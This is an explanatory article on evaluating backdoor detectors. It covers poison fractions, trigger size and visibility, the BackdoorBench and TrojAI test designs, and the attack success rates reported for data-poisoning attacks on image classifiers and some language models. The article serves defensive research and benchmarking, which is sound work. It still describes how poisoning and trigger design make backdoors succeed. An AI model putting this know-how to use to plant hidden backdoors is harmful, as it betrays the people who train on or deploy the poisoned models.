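# Varying poison fraction and trigger properties in tests of backdoor detectors

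## Backdoors, triggers and the two kinds of detector

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker builds into a machine-learning model. The model works normally on ordinary inputs and misbehaves only when an input contains a trigger, a feature the attacker chose in advance, such as a sticker on a road sign or an odd phrase in a sentence. Attackers can plant a backdoor by editing a model's internal weights, but the most common method in the research literature is data poisoning. The attacker adds altered examples to the training data, and whoever trains a model on that data installs the backdoor without knowing it. The risk has grown as more people train models on data scraped from the web and download finished models from third parties.

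Researchers have proposed many methods for detecting backdoors. They test a method by planting backdoors and counting how many it finds, so the result depends partly on which backdoors they plant.

### A backdoor made from one bright pixel

The first published attack of this kind on deep networks appeared in *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) and is also one of the simplest. It used MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Gu et al. copied some randomly chosen training images, brightened a single pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy, and gave the copies a false label. In one run, copies of the digit 1 were labelled 5. Gu et al. then added the copies to the training set and trained an ordinary network on it. That corner is always dark in genuine MNIST images, so the bright pixel could not appear by accident.

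Ordinary training cannot distinguish a trigger from a legitimate feature. It adjusts the network to predict the labels, and in the altered copies the bright pixel predicts the label while the shape of the digit does not. The network therefore learns to classify by shape unless the pixel is lit. Gu and colleagues found filters in the network's first layer that responded specifically to the trigger.

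Gu and colleagues repeated the attack for all 90 ordered pairs of digits. On clean images, the backdoored networks' error rate was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of an honestly trained network, and sometimes slightly below it. On images with the bright pixel, the networks gave the attacker's label at least 99.91% of the time. In a second experiment, with traffic signs and a trigger the size of a Post-it note, the backdoored networks classified more than 90% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. The researchers also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real yellow Post-it stuck on it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

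The target class is the label the attacker wants, which is 5 in the digit example and speed limit in the traffic example. Two numbers describe how well an attack worked. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary test inputs. A good attack barely changes it, so the attack won't show up in a normal validation test. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen output.

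ASR should exclude test images that already belong to the target class, because a model that gets them right has not been fooled. *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026), a study of backdoors in models trained on paired images and text, leaves such images out of its ASR. With ten equally common classes, counting them would give a clean model an ASR of about 10%. Even without them, a clean model's ASR is not always zero. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) found that a network trained only on clean data gave the target label to 8% of triggered images for one of their attacks.

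The attacker in these examples changes labels. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class, so their labels stay correct. Human reviewers find these images harder to spot, since a picture of a frog labelled "frog" looks fine. The attack is also more realistic when someone other than the attacker does the labelling, though NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes that it typically needs more poisoned examples.

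### Data detectors and model detectors

A defender might hold the training data or might hold only the finished model, and different methods suit the two cases.

A data detector tries to pick out the poisoned examples in a training set. It outputs either a score for each example or a list of suspects, which the defender can delete before training again. Tran and colleagues' method, a typical one, first trains a network on the suspect data, poison included, and uses it only to score the images. For each class, the method collects the network's internal representation of every image, finds the direction in which those representations vary most, and scores each image by how far it lies from the class average along that direction. Finally, it removes the images with the highest scores.

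A model detector examines a trained model and usually outputs a single probability that it contains a backdoor. The model may come with a few clean examples, but not with its training set. TrojAI, a research programme of the US intelligence community, concentrated on this case. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) explains that many organisations acquire models from vendors or public repositories and know little or nothing about the data used to train them. Some of TrojAI's detectors looked for statistical anomalies in the weights. Others used trigger inversion, a search for an input change that would act as a trigger.

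The literature has several names for this split. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, a public benchmark of attacks and defences, distinguish "poisoned sample detection" from "backdoor detection". *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) uses the terms data-level and model-level defences, and its data-level group also includes filters that screen inputs once a model is in use. Others sort methods by the stage at which the defender applies them, which can put the same method in different groups. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, classify the method of Tran and colleagues as a defence applied during training, while Wu and colleagues classify it as one applied after training. Sorting methods by what they judge avoids this inconsistency.

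Varying the amount of poison affects the two kinds of detector differently. A data detector looks for the poisoned examples themselves, so changing their number changes its task directly. A model detector never receives those examples, so the amount of poison can affect its result only by changing what the model learns in training.

### Scoring a detector

A detector's true positive rate is the share of poisoned items it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean items it flags. The items are training examples for a data detector and whole models for a model detector, so measuring both rates for a model detector requires a collection of backdoored and clean models.

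Tran and colleagues tested their method on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. In one setting, they added 500 poisoned images to a class of 5,000 clean ones. The defender supplies an upper bound on the number of poisoned images, and the algorithm discards one and a half times that many. If the bound is exactly right, it discards 750 images. In several runs this removed every poisoned image, a true positive rate of 100%. The other 250 discarded images must have been clean, so the false positive rate within that class was 5%. But the defender does not know which class the attacker chose, and the algorithm as written discards 750 images from every class. Over the whole dataset, it discards 7,000 of the 50,000 clean images, or 14%.

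Even when a detector's true and false positive rates stay the same, the share of flagged images that are clean also depends on the poison fraction. Suppose a detector has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%, and the dataset contains 50,000 images. If 5,000 of them are poisoned, the detector flags 4,750 poisoned images and 2,250 clean ones. If only 50 are poisoned, it flags about 48 poisoned images and roughly 2,500 clean ones, so 98% of the flagged images are clean.

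Most detectors return a score, and the user chooses the threshold above which an item counts as suspicious. Lowering the threshold raises both the true positive rate and the false positive rate. Plotting the first against the second at every threshold gives the ROC curve, and the area under it, the ROC AUC, summarizes the detector's performance in one number. This area equals the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so it is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

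Reese and colleagues report that TrojAI first ranked detectors by cross-entropy, which penalises probabilities more the further they are from the truth, and confident mistakes very heavily. Teams with fairly accurate detectors spent their time recalibrating probabilities and clipping the extreme ones, and the programme eventually switched to ROC AUC, which depends only on how a detector ranks the models. A detector that gives 0.6 to every backdoored model and 0.4 to every clean one has an ROC AUC of 1, but its cross-entropy is 0.51, only somewhat better than the 0.69 it would get by answering 0.5 every time.

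The drawback is that a user with one suspect model cannot use ROC AUC to choose a threshold. ROC AUC also includes performance at thresholds that nobody would use. Someone looking for 50 poisoned images among 50,000 can tolerate only a tiny false positive rate, and a detector with a high ROC AUC can still do badly at such low rates. *When Modalities Fail to Tango* therefore also reports the false positive rate at the threshold that catches every poisoned example.

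A clean but badly trained model may consistently confuse two classes, and a detector can mistake this for a backdoor. Reese and colleagues describe false positives as a major issue throughout TrojAI, and many turned out to be ordinary misclassification.

### Three ways of stating the amount of poison

The usual measure of the amount of poisoning is the poison fraction, the share of all training examples that are poisoned. Two other measures are the poison count, which is the number of poisoned examples, and the within-class fraction, which is the poisoned share of the examples with the target label. The within-class fraction best describes the task for the many data detectors that examine the data one class at a time.

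The conversion is easy for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, 5,000 in each class (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). Suppose the attacker takes M images from the other nine classes, adds the trigger and relabels them as the target class. The target class then has 5,000 clean images and M poisoned ones, so the within-class fraction is M / (5,000 + M). The table gives this fraction for the five poison fractions that BackdoorBench uses. The last column gives it for CIFAR-100, which also has 50,000 training images but only 500 in each of its 100 classes.

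| Poison fraction | Poison count | CIFAR-10 images with the target label | Within-class fraction, CIFAR-10 | Within-class fraction, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50 | 5,050 | 1.0% | 9.1% |
| 0.5% | 250 | 5,250 | 4.8% | 33% |
| 1% | 500 | 5,500 | 9.1% | 50% |
| 5% | 2,500 | 7,500 | 33% | 83% |
| 10% | 5,000 | 10,000 | 50% | 91% |

A poison fraction of 1% is 500 images on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10 these are about one in eleven of the images in their class, but on CIFAR-100 they are half, so it is not obvious which half is the anomaly. The mathematical guarantee behind the method of Tran and colleagues assumes that the poisoned share of a class stays below one half. This assumption fails at a poison fraction of 10% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100.

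Papers also calculate the poison fraction differently. Tran and colleagues count 250 poisoned images as 5% because they divide by the 5,000 clean images in the chosen class. BackdoorBench divides by the whole training set, which makes the same attack 0.5%. The two papers' "5%" results therefore come from attacks that differ tenfold in size.

Smaller discrepancies come from how the attacker picks the images and whether the originals stay in the dataset. Wu and colleagues note that most studies draw the images at random from the whole dataset, so on CIFAR-10 about a tenth already belong to the target class. This raises the within-class fraction from 50% to about 53% in the bottom row and barely changes it in the top row. Gu and colleagues kept the originals and added poisoned copies, so 5,000 copies added to 50,000 images make up 9.1% of the total, not 10%.

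Clean-label attacks follow a different formula because no image changes class. The target class stays at 5,000 images, so the within-class fraction is M / 5,000. The attacker can poison at most the whole target class, which on CIFAR-100 is only 1% of the dataset. Abad and colleagues ran into this limit when they tried to test a clean-label attack at the same poison fractions as the other attacks. On ImageNet-1K, which has a thousand classes, even poisoning an entire class did not reach the fractions they wanted.

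### What tests vary

Tests vary four properties of the planted backdoor. The poison fraction is the share of the training data that carries the trigger. Trigger size ranges from a single pixel to a pattern spread over the whole image. Visibility is distinct from size, since a faint pattern can cover every pixel and still go unnoticed. Target type covers which inputs the trigger affects, which label it produces, and whether the attacker relabels the poisoned examples.

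These properties interact. Gu and colleagues also tried an attack in which the trigger makes the model classify each digit as the next one up, so that every class is a target. On CIFAR-10, 5,000 poisoned images spread evenly across all ten classes would make up 10% of each class, instead of half of a single target class.

No study covers every combination, and most cover few. Abad and colleagues found that papers on defences most often use poison fractions of 1% and 5%, and mostly test visible triggers on relabelled images. A detector's score at one setting may help predict its score at others, since NIST states that cleaning the training data works better when the attacker controls a relatively large fraction of it. But Abad and colleagues found that a defence that succeeds at a hard setting does not always succeed at easier ones. One of the defences they tested, which clusters the training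 data, left the plain patch attack from *BadNets* with an ASR of 93.8%.

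## How BackdoorBench and TrojAI choose the attacks they test

BackdoorBench and TrojAI both use thousands of planted backdoors, but these were chosen in different ways. BackdoorBench runs a fixed list of attacks, each at the same five poison fractions, so a researcher can follow one attack from 0.1% to 10% while the dataset and the network stay the same. TrojAI's test team drew many properties of each model's backdoor at random, so two models rarely have the same trigger at the same size and poison fraction. Random draws cover many more kinds of backdoor, but the poison fraction changes along with other properties.

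### The BackdoorBench grid

Wu and colleagues released the first version of BackdoorBench in 2022. They ran 8 attacks against 9 defences and a no-defence baseline, which makes 80 pairings. They repeated these at 5 poison fractions, on 4 datasets and with 5 network architectures, for 8,000 evaluations in total. In 2024 they added more attacks and defences and replaced most of the architectures.

| | 2022 | 2024 |
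|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 8 | 12 |
| Defences | 9, plus no defence | 16 |
| Poison fractions | 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5%, 10% | 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5%, 10% |
| Datasets | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, GTSRB, Tiny ImageNet | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, GTSRB, Tiny ImageNet |
| Architectures | PreAct-ResNet18, VGG-19, EfficientNet-B3, MobileNetV3-Large, DenseNet-161 | PreAct-ResNet18, VGG19-BN, ConvNeXt-tiny, ViT-B/16 |
| Cells in the full grid | 8,000 | 15,360 |
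| Evaluations reported | 8,000 | 11,492 |

GTSRB is a set of traffic-sign photographs in 43 classes, and Tiny ImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The 2024 software library contains 20 attacks and 32 defences, but the grid includes only 12 of the attacks and 16 of the defences.

The 2024 total is 3,868 short of a full grid, or about a quarter. Wu and colleagues describe their set-up as covering every pair in every setting, which does not explain the gap. Some cells look impossible to fill. A clean-label attack can poison only its target class, so it cannot reach two of the five fractions on CIFAR-100 or three of them on Tiny ImageNet, where each class is only 0.5% of the data. Wu and colleagues ran at least two clean-label attacks, LC and SIG, which would account for 640 missing cells (5 settings × 2 attacks × 16 defences × 4 architectures). That is only part of the gap,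 so anyone who needs a particular cell has to look for it on the project's online leaderboard. The same limit applies to the 2022 grid, whose size Wu and colleagues sometimes give as "up to 8,000".

Every dataset is tested at the same poison fractions, but these correspond to different shares of the target class. On Tiny ImageNet, which has only 500 training images per class, a poison fraction of 0.1% makes up a sixth of the target class, compared with 1% of it on CIFAR-10. Comparisons between fractions are therefore safest within one dataset.

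Wu and colleagues note that an attack's success often varies a lot between repeated runs, because each run poisons a different random selection of images. They compared random selection with three other ways of picking the images, and the method made more difference at a poison fraction of 1% than at 10%. A small difference between two cells at low fractions may therefore be due to which images happened to be poisoned.

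### The attacks in BackdoorBench

Wu and colleagues classify each attack by what the attacker controls, what the trigger looks like and what happens to the labels. Some attackers can only alter the training data, but in attacks such as WaNet and Input-aware, the attacker also runs the training and can optimise the trigger and the model's weights together. In these attacks, the poison fraction is a less complete measure of the attacker's effort, because the attacker can also strengthen the backdoor in other ways.

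The classification records whether the trigger is visible or invisible, whether it is local (a patch) or global (spread over the whole image), and whether it is the same for every poisoned image. The attack from *BadNets* is visible, local and the same for every image. Blended, which mixes a faint pattern into the whole picture, is invisible, global and the same for every image. SSBA is also invisible and global, but it generates a different pattern for each image, which makes it harder for a defender to find one common feature. Of the 20 attacks in the library, 14 use one trigger for all images and 6 tailor it to each image.

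Labels are "inconsistent" if the attacker relabels the poisoned images and "consistent", or clean-label, if not. The 2024 classification lists five attacks as consistent. It probably includes Marksman by mistake, since Wu and colleagues give it as an example of an inconsistent attack elsewhere in the same paper.

The list covers a wide variety of triggers, but it does not separate visibility from size. All 12 invisible attacks are global, and all 8 visible attacks except Marksman are local. If a detector does well on patches and badly on faint whole-image patterns, testers can't tell from these attacks whether the faintness or the coverage caused the difference. The grid also has no separate setting for trigger size. Each attack comes with its own trigger, so testers can only change the size by switching to a different attack.

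### What BackdoorBench measures

BackdoorBench mainly measures how much of a backdoor remains after a defence, which is a different matter from whether a detector found it. Wu and colleagues report clean accuracy and ASR after the defence, as well as robust accuracy, the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to their true class. They also combine the changes in ASR and clean accuracy into a single score, the defence effectiveness rate (DER):

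DER = (drop in ASR − drop in clean accuracy + 1) / 2

If ASR or clean accuracy rises, its drop counts as zero. A defence that changes neither scores 0.5. A defence that cuts ASR from 95% to 5% and lowers clean accuracy by two percentage points scores 0.94.

DER is hard to compare across poison fractions. If an attack reaches an ASR of only 10% because very few images carry the trigger, a defence that removes the backdoor completely scores 0.55, barely more than one that does nothing. A low DER at a low poison fraction can therefore mean that the defence failed or that there was little to remove, and readers need the ASR without a defence to tell which.

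For a data detector such as Tran and colleagues' method, BackdoorBench reports how the model behaves after the defender has deleted the flagged images and retrained. None of its five metrics is a true or false positive rate. The retrained model's behavior depends both on how many poisoned images the detector missed and on how many the attack needs. If a few dozen leftover images are enough to plant the backdoor, a detector that removed 95% of the poisoned images can look useless.

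The overview figures in the 2024 paper all use a poison fraction of 5% on PreAct-ResNet18. From these, Wu and colleagues conclude that most defences easily remove the BadNets attack, while Blended withstands most defences on all four datasets. At 5%, a third of the target class on CIFAR-10 is poisoned, so these conclusions apply to a heavily poisoned dataset. A separate analysis in the paper covers all five poison fractions, on CIFAR-10 with the same architecture.

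Users can measure detection rates at the other fractions themselves, because the project lets them download the poisoned data and the trained model for each setting. With these, they can test either a data detector or a model detector.

### TrojAI's rounds and sealed test sets

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, announced TrojAI in February 2019 and started the work in 2020. According to IARPA's *TrojAI* page, the goal was software that checks a finished model for backdoors before anyone deploys it.

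Reese and colleagues write that finding poisoned examples in a dataset was outside TrojAI's initial scope, though some teams explored it a little. The competition results therefore concern detectors that examine models rather than datasets.

TrojAI ran as a series of competitions, called rounds. Research teams under four lead contractors built the detectors, and a separate test team from NIST and three other institutions built the models. The rounds began with image classifiers in June 2020 and later covered text models, object detectors, malware classifiers, reinforcement learning agents and large language models. In 2022 IARPA extended the programme to cover removing backdoors as well as detecting them. In total, the test team built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors.

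For most rounds the test team divided the models into training, test and holdout sets. It published the training set, which the research teams used to build their detectors. It kept the test set on NIST's servers, where each research team could submit a detector roughly every 12 hours and see its score. The detectors ran without internet access, and no research team saw the test models. A research team could still learn about them indirectly by submitting many variants and keeping whatever raised the score. The test team used the holdout set to check for this.

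Reese and colleagues compared the three sets in round 4. Several detectors did better on the training models than on the sealed ones, so their builders had overfitted to the public data. But scores on the test set were not much better than on the holdout set, which suggests that the teams had not overfitted to the test set through repeated submissions.

The sets varied widely in size. Round 1 had 1,000 training models and 100 models in each of the sealed sets. In later rounds the test team published fewer models, sometimes only one clean and one backdoored, to encourage detectors that would work on unfamiliar models. A round on large language models in April 2024 had 12 training models and 12 test models. A test set with perhaps six backdoored models is too small to measure the effect of the poison fraction.

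The switch from cross-entropy to ROC AUC also makes the early and late leaderboards hard to compare. Even when the metric is the same, NIST warns that a leaderboard score applies only to its own dataset and does not indicate a detector's general quality. Reese and colleagues confirmed this when they ran detectors from rounds 2, 3 and 4 on one another's models. The ARM-UCSD team's round 3 detectors did well on round 3 but poorly on rounds 2 and 4, although all three rounds used image classifiers trained on synthetic traffic signs. Another team's detectors generalised better with each round.

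### The triggers in TrojAI

In the early rounds the test team made its images by placing invented traffic signs on photographs of roads, which let it control the sign, the background, the weather and the trigger. The triggers in round 1 were single-colour polygons with 3 to 12 sides, pasted onto the sign. According to NIST's *image-classification-jun2020* page, a software bug caused four training models and two test models to be labelled "poisoned" although they contained no trigger. Calling those two test models clean was correct but counted as a miss, which is a noticeable error in a test set with only about 50 backdoored models.

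Round 2 added filters of the kind found in photo apps, such as a sepia tint. Reese and colleagues explain that these filters are a problem for many trigger inversion methods, which look for a compact patch rather than a colour change over the whole image.

The TrojAI test team had planned the rounds to get harder, but it also had to correct problems with the data. *Round 3 is Now Live!* (2020) lists concern about false positives in round 2 as one reason for starting round 3. The new round kept round 2's design and added adversarial training, which trains the model on inputs altered to fool it. Clean models often have weak spots where a small patch changes the output, and a detector can mistake these for planted triggers. Adversarial training makes such weak spots rarer.

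Round 4 brought subtler triggers. TrojAI (2020), in *Round4 Is Now Live*, announced the first models with several triggers at once and the first triggers that work only under certain conditions. Reese and colleagues describe models with up to four triggers, each with its own source class and target class. They also describe three kinds of condition:

- A class-conditional trigger works only on images of one class. A red polygon might turn class 2 into class 3 and have no effect on any other sign.
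- A spatial trigger works only in a particular place, for example at the bottom left of the sign.
- A spectral trigger works only in a particular colour, so the same polygon does nothing in blue.

To teach a model such a condition, the test team often added decoys, which are images that carry a trigger but keep their correct label. Without them, the model could learn to react to the polygon wherever it appears. Decoys make it harder to count poisoned images, because more images carry a trigger than have a false label.

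In object detection, where a model draws boxes around objects in an image, triggers could also delete a box, move it or add a false one. One trigger made the model miss a single zebra in a herd while still detecting the others. In several of the malware and network traffic rounds, the test team used clean-label attacks, adding triggers only to benign files.

Text triggers were words or short phrases, such as "standard" and "Sobriety checkpoint in Germany" in round 9 (NIST's *nlp-summary-jan2022* page). That round had 17 trigger configurations across three tasks: judging whether a film review is positive, labelling names in a text, and finding the answer to a question in a passage. Some triggers worked only in one half of the text. The test team also put harmless triggers into clean models and into the wrong places in backdoored ones, so that a detector couldn't succeed just by finding that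 a model had seen an odd phrase.

The large language models could unexpectedly reproduce their triggers. The test team had fine-tuned one model on the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer", and it completed the phrase when given only the word "mercury". A detector could therefore recover the trigger by generating text from the model. For later models, the test team changed the trigger's effect instead of its form. In one case, the model answered the question correctly, then added an advertisement for an invented product.

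### How much poison TrojAI used

In the image rounds, NIST stated the amount of poison as a within-class fraction. In round 1, the test team used two levels of this fraction and two levels of trigger size, with some random variation around each level. NIST's *image-classification-aug2020* page lists continuous ranges instead for round 2, and its *image-classification-dec2020* page lists the same ranges for round 3.

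| Round | Trigger | Trigger size | Poisoned share of the target class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Polygon | About 6% or 20% of the sign, each ±4 points | About 10% or 50%, each ±5 points |
| 2 | Polygon or filter | 2% to 25% of the image | 1% to 50% |
| 3 | Polygon or filter | 2% to 25% of the image | 1% to 50% |
| 9 | Word or phrase | Not applicable | No range given |

NIST gives trigger sizes as a share of the sign in round 1 and as a share of the image in round 2, so the sizes are not directly comparable.

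The poison fraction depends on both the within-class fraction and the number of classes, which ranged from 5 to 25 in the round 2 models. If the classes were equally large and the poisoned images came from other classes, a within-class fraction of 10% corresponds to a poison fraction of 2.2% in a model with 5 classes and 0.44% in a model with 25. Under the same assumptions, the poison fraction runs from about 0.04% to 20% over the full range of within-class fractions and class counts.

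The five poison fractions in BackdoorBench correspond to within-class fractions of 1% to 50% on CIFAR-10, the same range as in TrojAI's round 2. Two of BackdoorBench's five fall below 5%, but if the test team drew the round 2 values evenly from that range, only about 8% of the backdoored models did. That would be about 45 models in the training set and 6 in the test set, so a detector could miss all 6 and still rank near the top of the leaderboard.

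### Isolating the poison fraction

To test whether a detector fails at low poison fractions, a researcher could use BackdoorBench's five PreAct-ResNet18 models with the *BadNets* attack on CIFAR-10, which differ only in their poisoned images. If the detector finds the backdoor at 1% but misses it at 0.1%, the lower fraction is the likely cause, and repeated runs can rule out chance. The lower fraction may also have produced a weaker backdoor, so the researcher would need to check ASR at each fraction. The result would hold for one attack on one dataset, and it may not apply to others, since *BadNets* and Blended differ in the overview figures.

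TrojAI has no such ready-made series. In round 2, the test team controlled the number of classes (two levels), the trigger type (two levels) and the number of classes under attack (one, two or all), and drew the architecture from a list of 22. The training set contained about 552 backdoored models, an average of only about two for each combination of these four factors. Models with the same combination could still differ in trigger size, colour, poison fraction, background and weather.

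A researcher can still estimate the effect of the poison fraction by averaging over the other factors. This works if the test team drew the factors independently and there are enough models, but some factors in TrojAI depend on each other. For instance, only polygon triggers have a number of sides, and filter triggers always cover the whole image. The test team also left out models that failed its accuracy requirements, which could make the remaining models with low poison fractions unrepresentative.

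Reese and colleagues ran into these difficulties in their analysis. Each round had about 50 recorded parameters on average, many of them redundant. They first plotted detectors' average error against individual parameters, including the poison fraction, and concluded that such plots often miss interactions between parameters and can mislead.

The variety is still valuable. A detector that looks only for patches might pass every *BadNets* test in BackdoorBench, at every poison fraction, but fail when the trigger is a sepia filter. A developer who tests on a few fixed attacks may also tune the detector to them without noticing, which is much harder to do when the triggers are drawn at random and hidden from the developer.

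Neither collection lets a tester find the exact poison fraction below which a detector fails. If a detector finds the *BadNets* images on CIFAR-10 at a poison fraction of 0.5% but not at 0.1%, its limit is between 50 and 250 poisoned images, and BackdoorBench has no setting in between. TrojAI's continuous ranges include intermediate values, but the models trained at those values also have different triggers.

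## How many poisoned examples a backdoor needs

An undetected backdoor does harm only if its trigger works. An attacker who poisons fewer examples leaves less evidence in the data but may also get a weaker backdoor.

### ASR at low and high poison fractions

Wu and colleagues found that, on CIFAR-10 without any defence, ASR rises with the poison fraction for most attacks in BackdoorBench. The trend held when they repeated the runs with five random seeds, and ASR varied little between seeds. They also remark that repeated attacks often fluctuate a lot, which is consistent with this small variation only if the seeds did not change which images were poisoned.

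With few poisoned images, the network also learns the trigger less stably. Wu, Chen and colleagues, in *Supplementary Material of “BackdoorBench”*, counted how often the network gave a training image its assigned label in one pass through the data but not in the next. This often happened more to poisoned images than to clean ones at poison fractions of 0.1% and 0.5%, but often less at 5% and 10%.

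Even at the same poison fraction, ASR varies with the attack, the architecture and the dataset. At 1%, Blended reached a similar ASR on three architectures, while BadNets did especially well on VGG-19-BN. Three attacks that vary the trigger from image to image (SSBA, WaNet and BPP) generally did worse on that network than on the others. At 5%, BadNets had a lower ASR on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, although the number of poisoned images was the same.

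Wu and colleagues compared ways to choose which images to poison. At a poison fraction of 1%, random selection generally worked better than picking the images that a clean model classified with the lowest confidence or the most evenly spread predictions. Picking images whose top two classes were nearly tied worked about as well as random selection. At 10%, the selection method mattered little.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) report results for weaker attacks in *PiDAn*, a study of a data detector. They used 20 classes from ILSVRC2012, a version of ImageNet, and normally added 400 poisoned images to a target class of 800 genuine ones. ASR ranged from 78.2% to 90.5% depending on the attack, and from 84.1% to 96.5% on GTSRB. At low poison levels, ASR fell to 65% on ILSVRC2012 and 80% on GTSRB. These lower figures appear to be for attacks where the number of poisoned images was 5% of the number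 of genuine images in the target class. On ILSVRC2012 that would be 40 images, or 0.25% of the dataset.

Their detector's score fell below its alarm threshold at that level, but they argue that evading detection this way makes the backdoor less reliable, since attacks usually succeed more than 95% of the time. But a trigger that works on two stop signs in three is still dangerous, and an attacker who can retry may need only one success.

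Some attacks fail when too few examples are poisoned. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, had to poison half of the target class to make two clean-label attacks, SIG and LC, strong enough to test. With a tenth of the class poisoned, SIG reached an ASR of 48.18% and LC only 1.78%. On CIFAR-10, half of the class is 2,500 images and a tenth is 500.

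| Attack | Dataset and network | Less poison | ASR | More poison | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIG | CIFAR-10, WRN-16-1 | 10% of target class | 48.18% | 50% of target class | 70.50% |
| LC | CIFAR-10, WRN-16-1 | 10% of target class | 1.78% | 50% of target class | 95.44% |
| BadNets | ImageNet-1K, ViT-T/16 | 1% of dataset | 0.19% | 10% of dataset | 97.89% |
| BadNets | ImageNet-1K, ViT-S/16 | 1% of dataset | 0.15% | 10% of dataset | 98.12% |
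| BadNets | ImageNet-1K, ViT-B/16 | 1% of dataset | 97.02% | 10% of dataset | 97.27% |

SIG weakens gradually as the amount of poison falls, while LC goes from almost always failing to almost always succeeding when the amount increases fivefold. Clean-label attacks are at a particular disadvantage because, as Zhu and colleagues describe it, the trigger competes with the genuine features of the target class. A picture of a frog labelled "frog" already contains enough information to predict its label, so training relies less on the trigger.

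The transformer results show that the poison fraction a backdoor needs depends heavily on the network. Poisoning 1% of the training images produced a working backdoor in the largest model but had almost no effect on the two smaller ones. If Zhu and colleagues used the full ImageNet-1K training set, that was about 12,800 poisoned images. Wu and colleagues, however, obtained a high ASR on ImageNet by poisoning only 0.1% of the images, using BadNets and Blended on PreAct-ResNet18. The two experiments used different networks and training procedures, and their results show that no single minimum fraction applies everywhere.

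Large tests often leave out the lowest poison fractions. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024) covers 16 defences and 288 attack scenarios, built with BackdoorBench's software, but only at poison fractions of 1%, 5% and 10%. It also leaves out the LIRA attack because it performed poorly in early trials. Both choices favour backdoors that work, and the study has no direct evidence on an attacker who plants 50 images in CIFAR-10.

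### Why a stronger trigger can make up for fewer examples

*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Xian and colleagues, 2024) includes the poison fraction and the trigger in one mathematical model. An input is a list of numbers, such as pixel values, and its label is 0 or 1. The attacker picks each training example with probability ρ (the poison fraction), adds a fixed list of numbers η (the trigger) to the input, and sets the label to 0. The length of η, written ‖η‖, measures how much the trigger changes the input.

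Their main theorem limits the model's error on triggered inputs. For common measures of error, such as the squared error, it reduces to:

error on triggered inputs ≤ (E + C × T) / ρ

E is the model's average error on the mixture of clean and poisoned data, and C is a constant. T measures how far the clean data spread in the direction of the trigger. It is the probability that a clean input lies at least ‖η‖/4 from the centre of its class in that direction, for whichever class makes this probability larger.

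The division by ρ reflects how little a rare group contributes to an average. Suppose the average error on the mixture is 0.05%. If poisoned examples make up 10% of the data, their error can be at most 0.5%, because a higher error would push the average above 0.05% even if the model made no errors on clean inputs. If they make up 0.1%, their error could be as high as 50%. Training that minimises the average error therefore does little to make the model learn a rare trigger. The limit for clean inputs divides by 1 − ρ instead, which is close to 1 when ρ is small, so a little poison hardly affects clean accuracy.

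A stronger trigger reduces T because it moves the poisoned inputs further from the clean ones. If the clean data follow a bell curve in the trigger's direction, T is 1% when the trigger is 10.3 standard deviations long and 0.1% when it is 13.2. A 28% longer trigger therefore offsets a tenfold cut in the poison fraction in the part of the formula that contains T, but it doesn't directly reduce the other part, E/ρ. This trade-off is only an inference from the theorem, which gives an upper limit on the error, not its exact value.

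A trigger's effectiveness depends on its direction as well as its length. At a given length, a trigger works best in the direction where the density of clean data falls fastest, which is the direction of least variance if the data are bell-shaped. Wang, Xian and colleagues tested this on two simulated clusters of points, with a poison fraction of 20%. The error on triggered inputs was lowest when the trigger was perpendicular to the line between the clusters, the direction in which the points had the least spread. If the clean data do not vary at all in some direction, even a tiny trigger in that direction succeeds once the dataset is large enough. One example is the corner pixel that Gu and colleagues brightened, which is always dark in the clean images.

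They also tested trigger strength on real images by pasting a small patch into the bottom right corner and varying its pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255. They kept the poison fraction at 5%.

| Pixel value of the patch | 1 | 3 | 10 | 15 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success on triggered inputs, MNIST | 72% | 91% | 97% | 97% | 99% |
| Success on triggered inputs, CIFAR-10 | 51% | 62% | 80% | 87% | 99% |

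The MNIST row is the cleaner test because the corner is black there, so the patch's pixel value equals the size of the change. CIFAR-10 images are photographs, and a nearly black patch can change a bright corner a lot. Even on MNIST, the faintest patch worked only 72% of the time, so the prediction for tiny triggers does not fully hold for a real network with limited data. Wu and colleagues also found that trigger strength, such as the patch size in BadNets or the mixing ratio in Blended, has a large effect on ASR.

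The theorem about tiny triggers assumes that the poison fraction stays fixed as the dataset grows. Wang, Xian and colleagues leave open whether an attack can succeed while the fraction shrinks towards zero, and they suspect the answer depends on the data and the learning algorithm.

### Fraction or count

The fraction shrinks in this way when an attacker plants a fixed number of examples in larger and larger datasets. Some learning algorithms would still learn the backdoor. For example, a classifier might label each input by a majority vote among the five most similar training examples. If triggered inputs resemble the poisoned examples more than any clean ones, three poisoned examples are enough, whether the dataset contains a thousand clean examples or a billion.

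Changing the number of poisoned images in CIFAR-10 can't show whether the fraction or the count matters, because both change together. To separate the two, a researcher has to vary the amount of clean data while keeping the number of poisoned examples fixed. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) did this with language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

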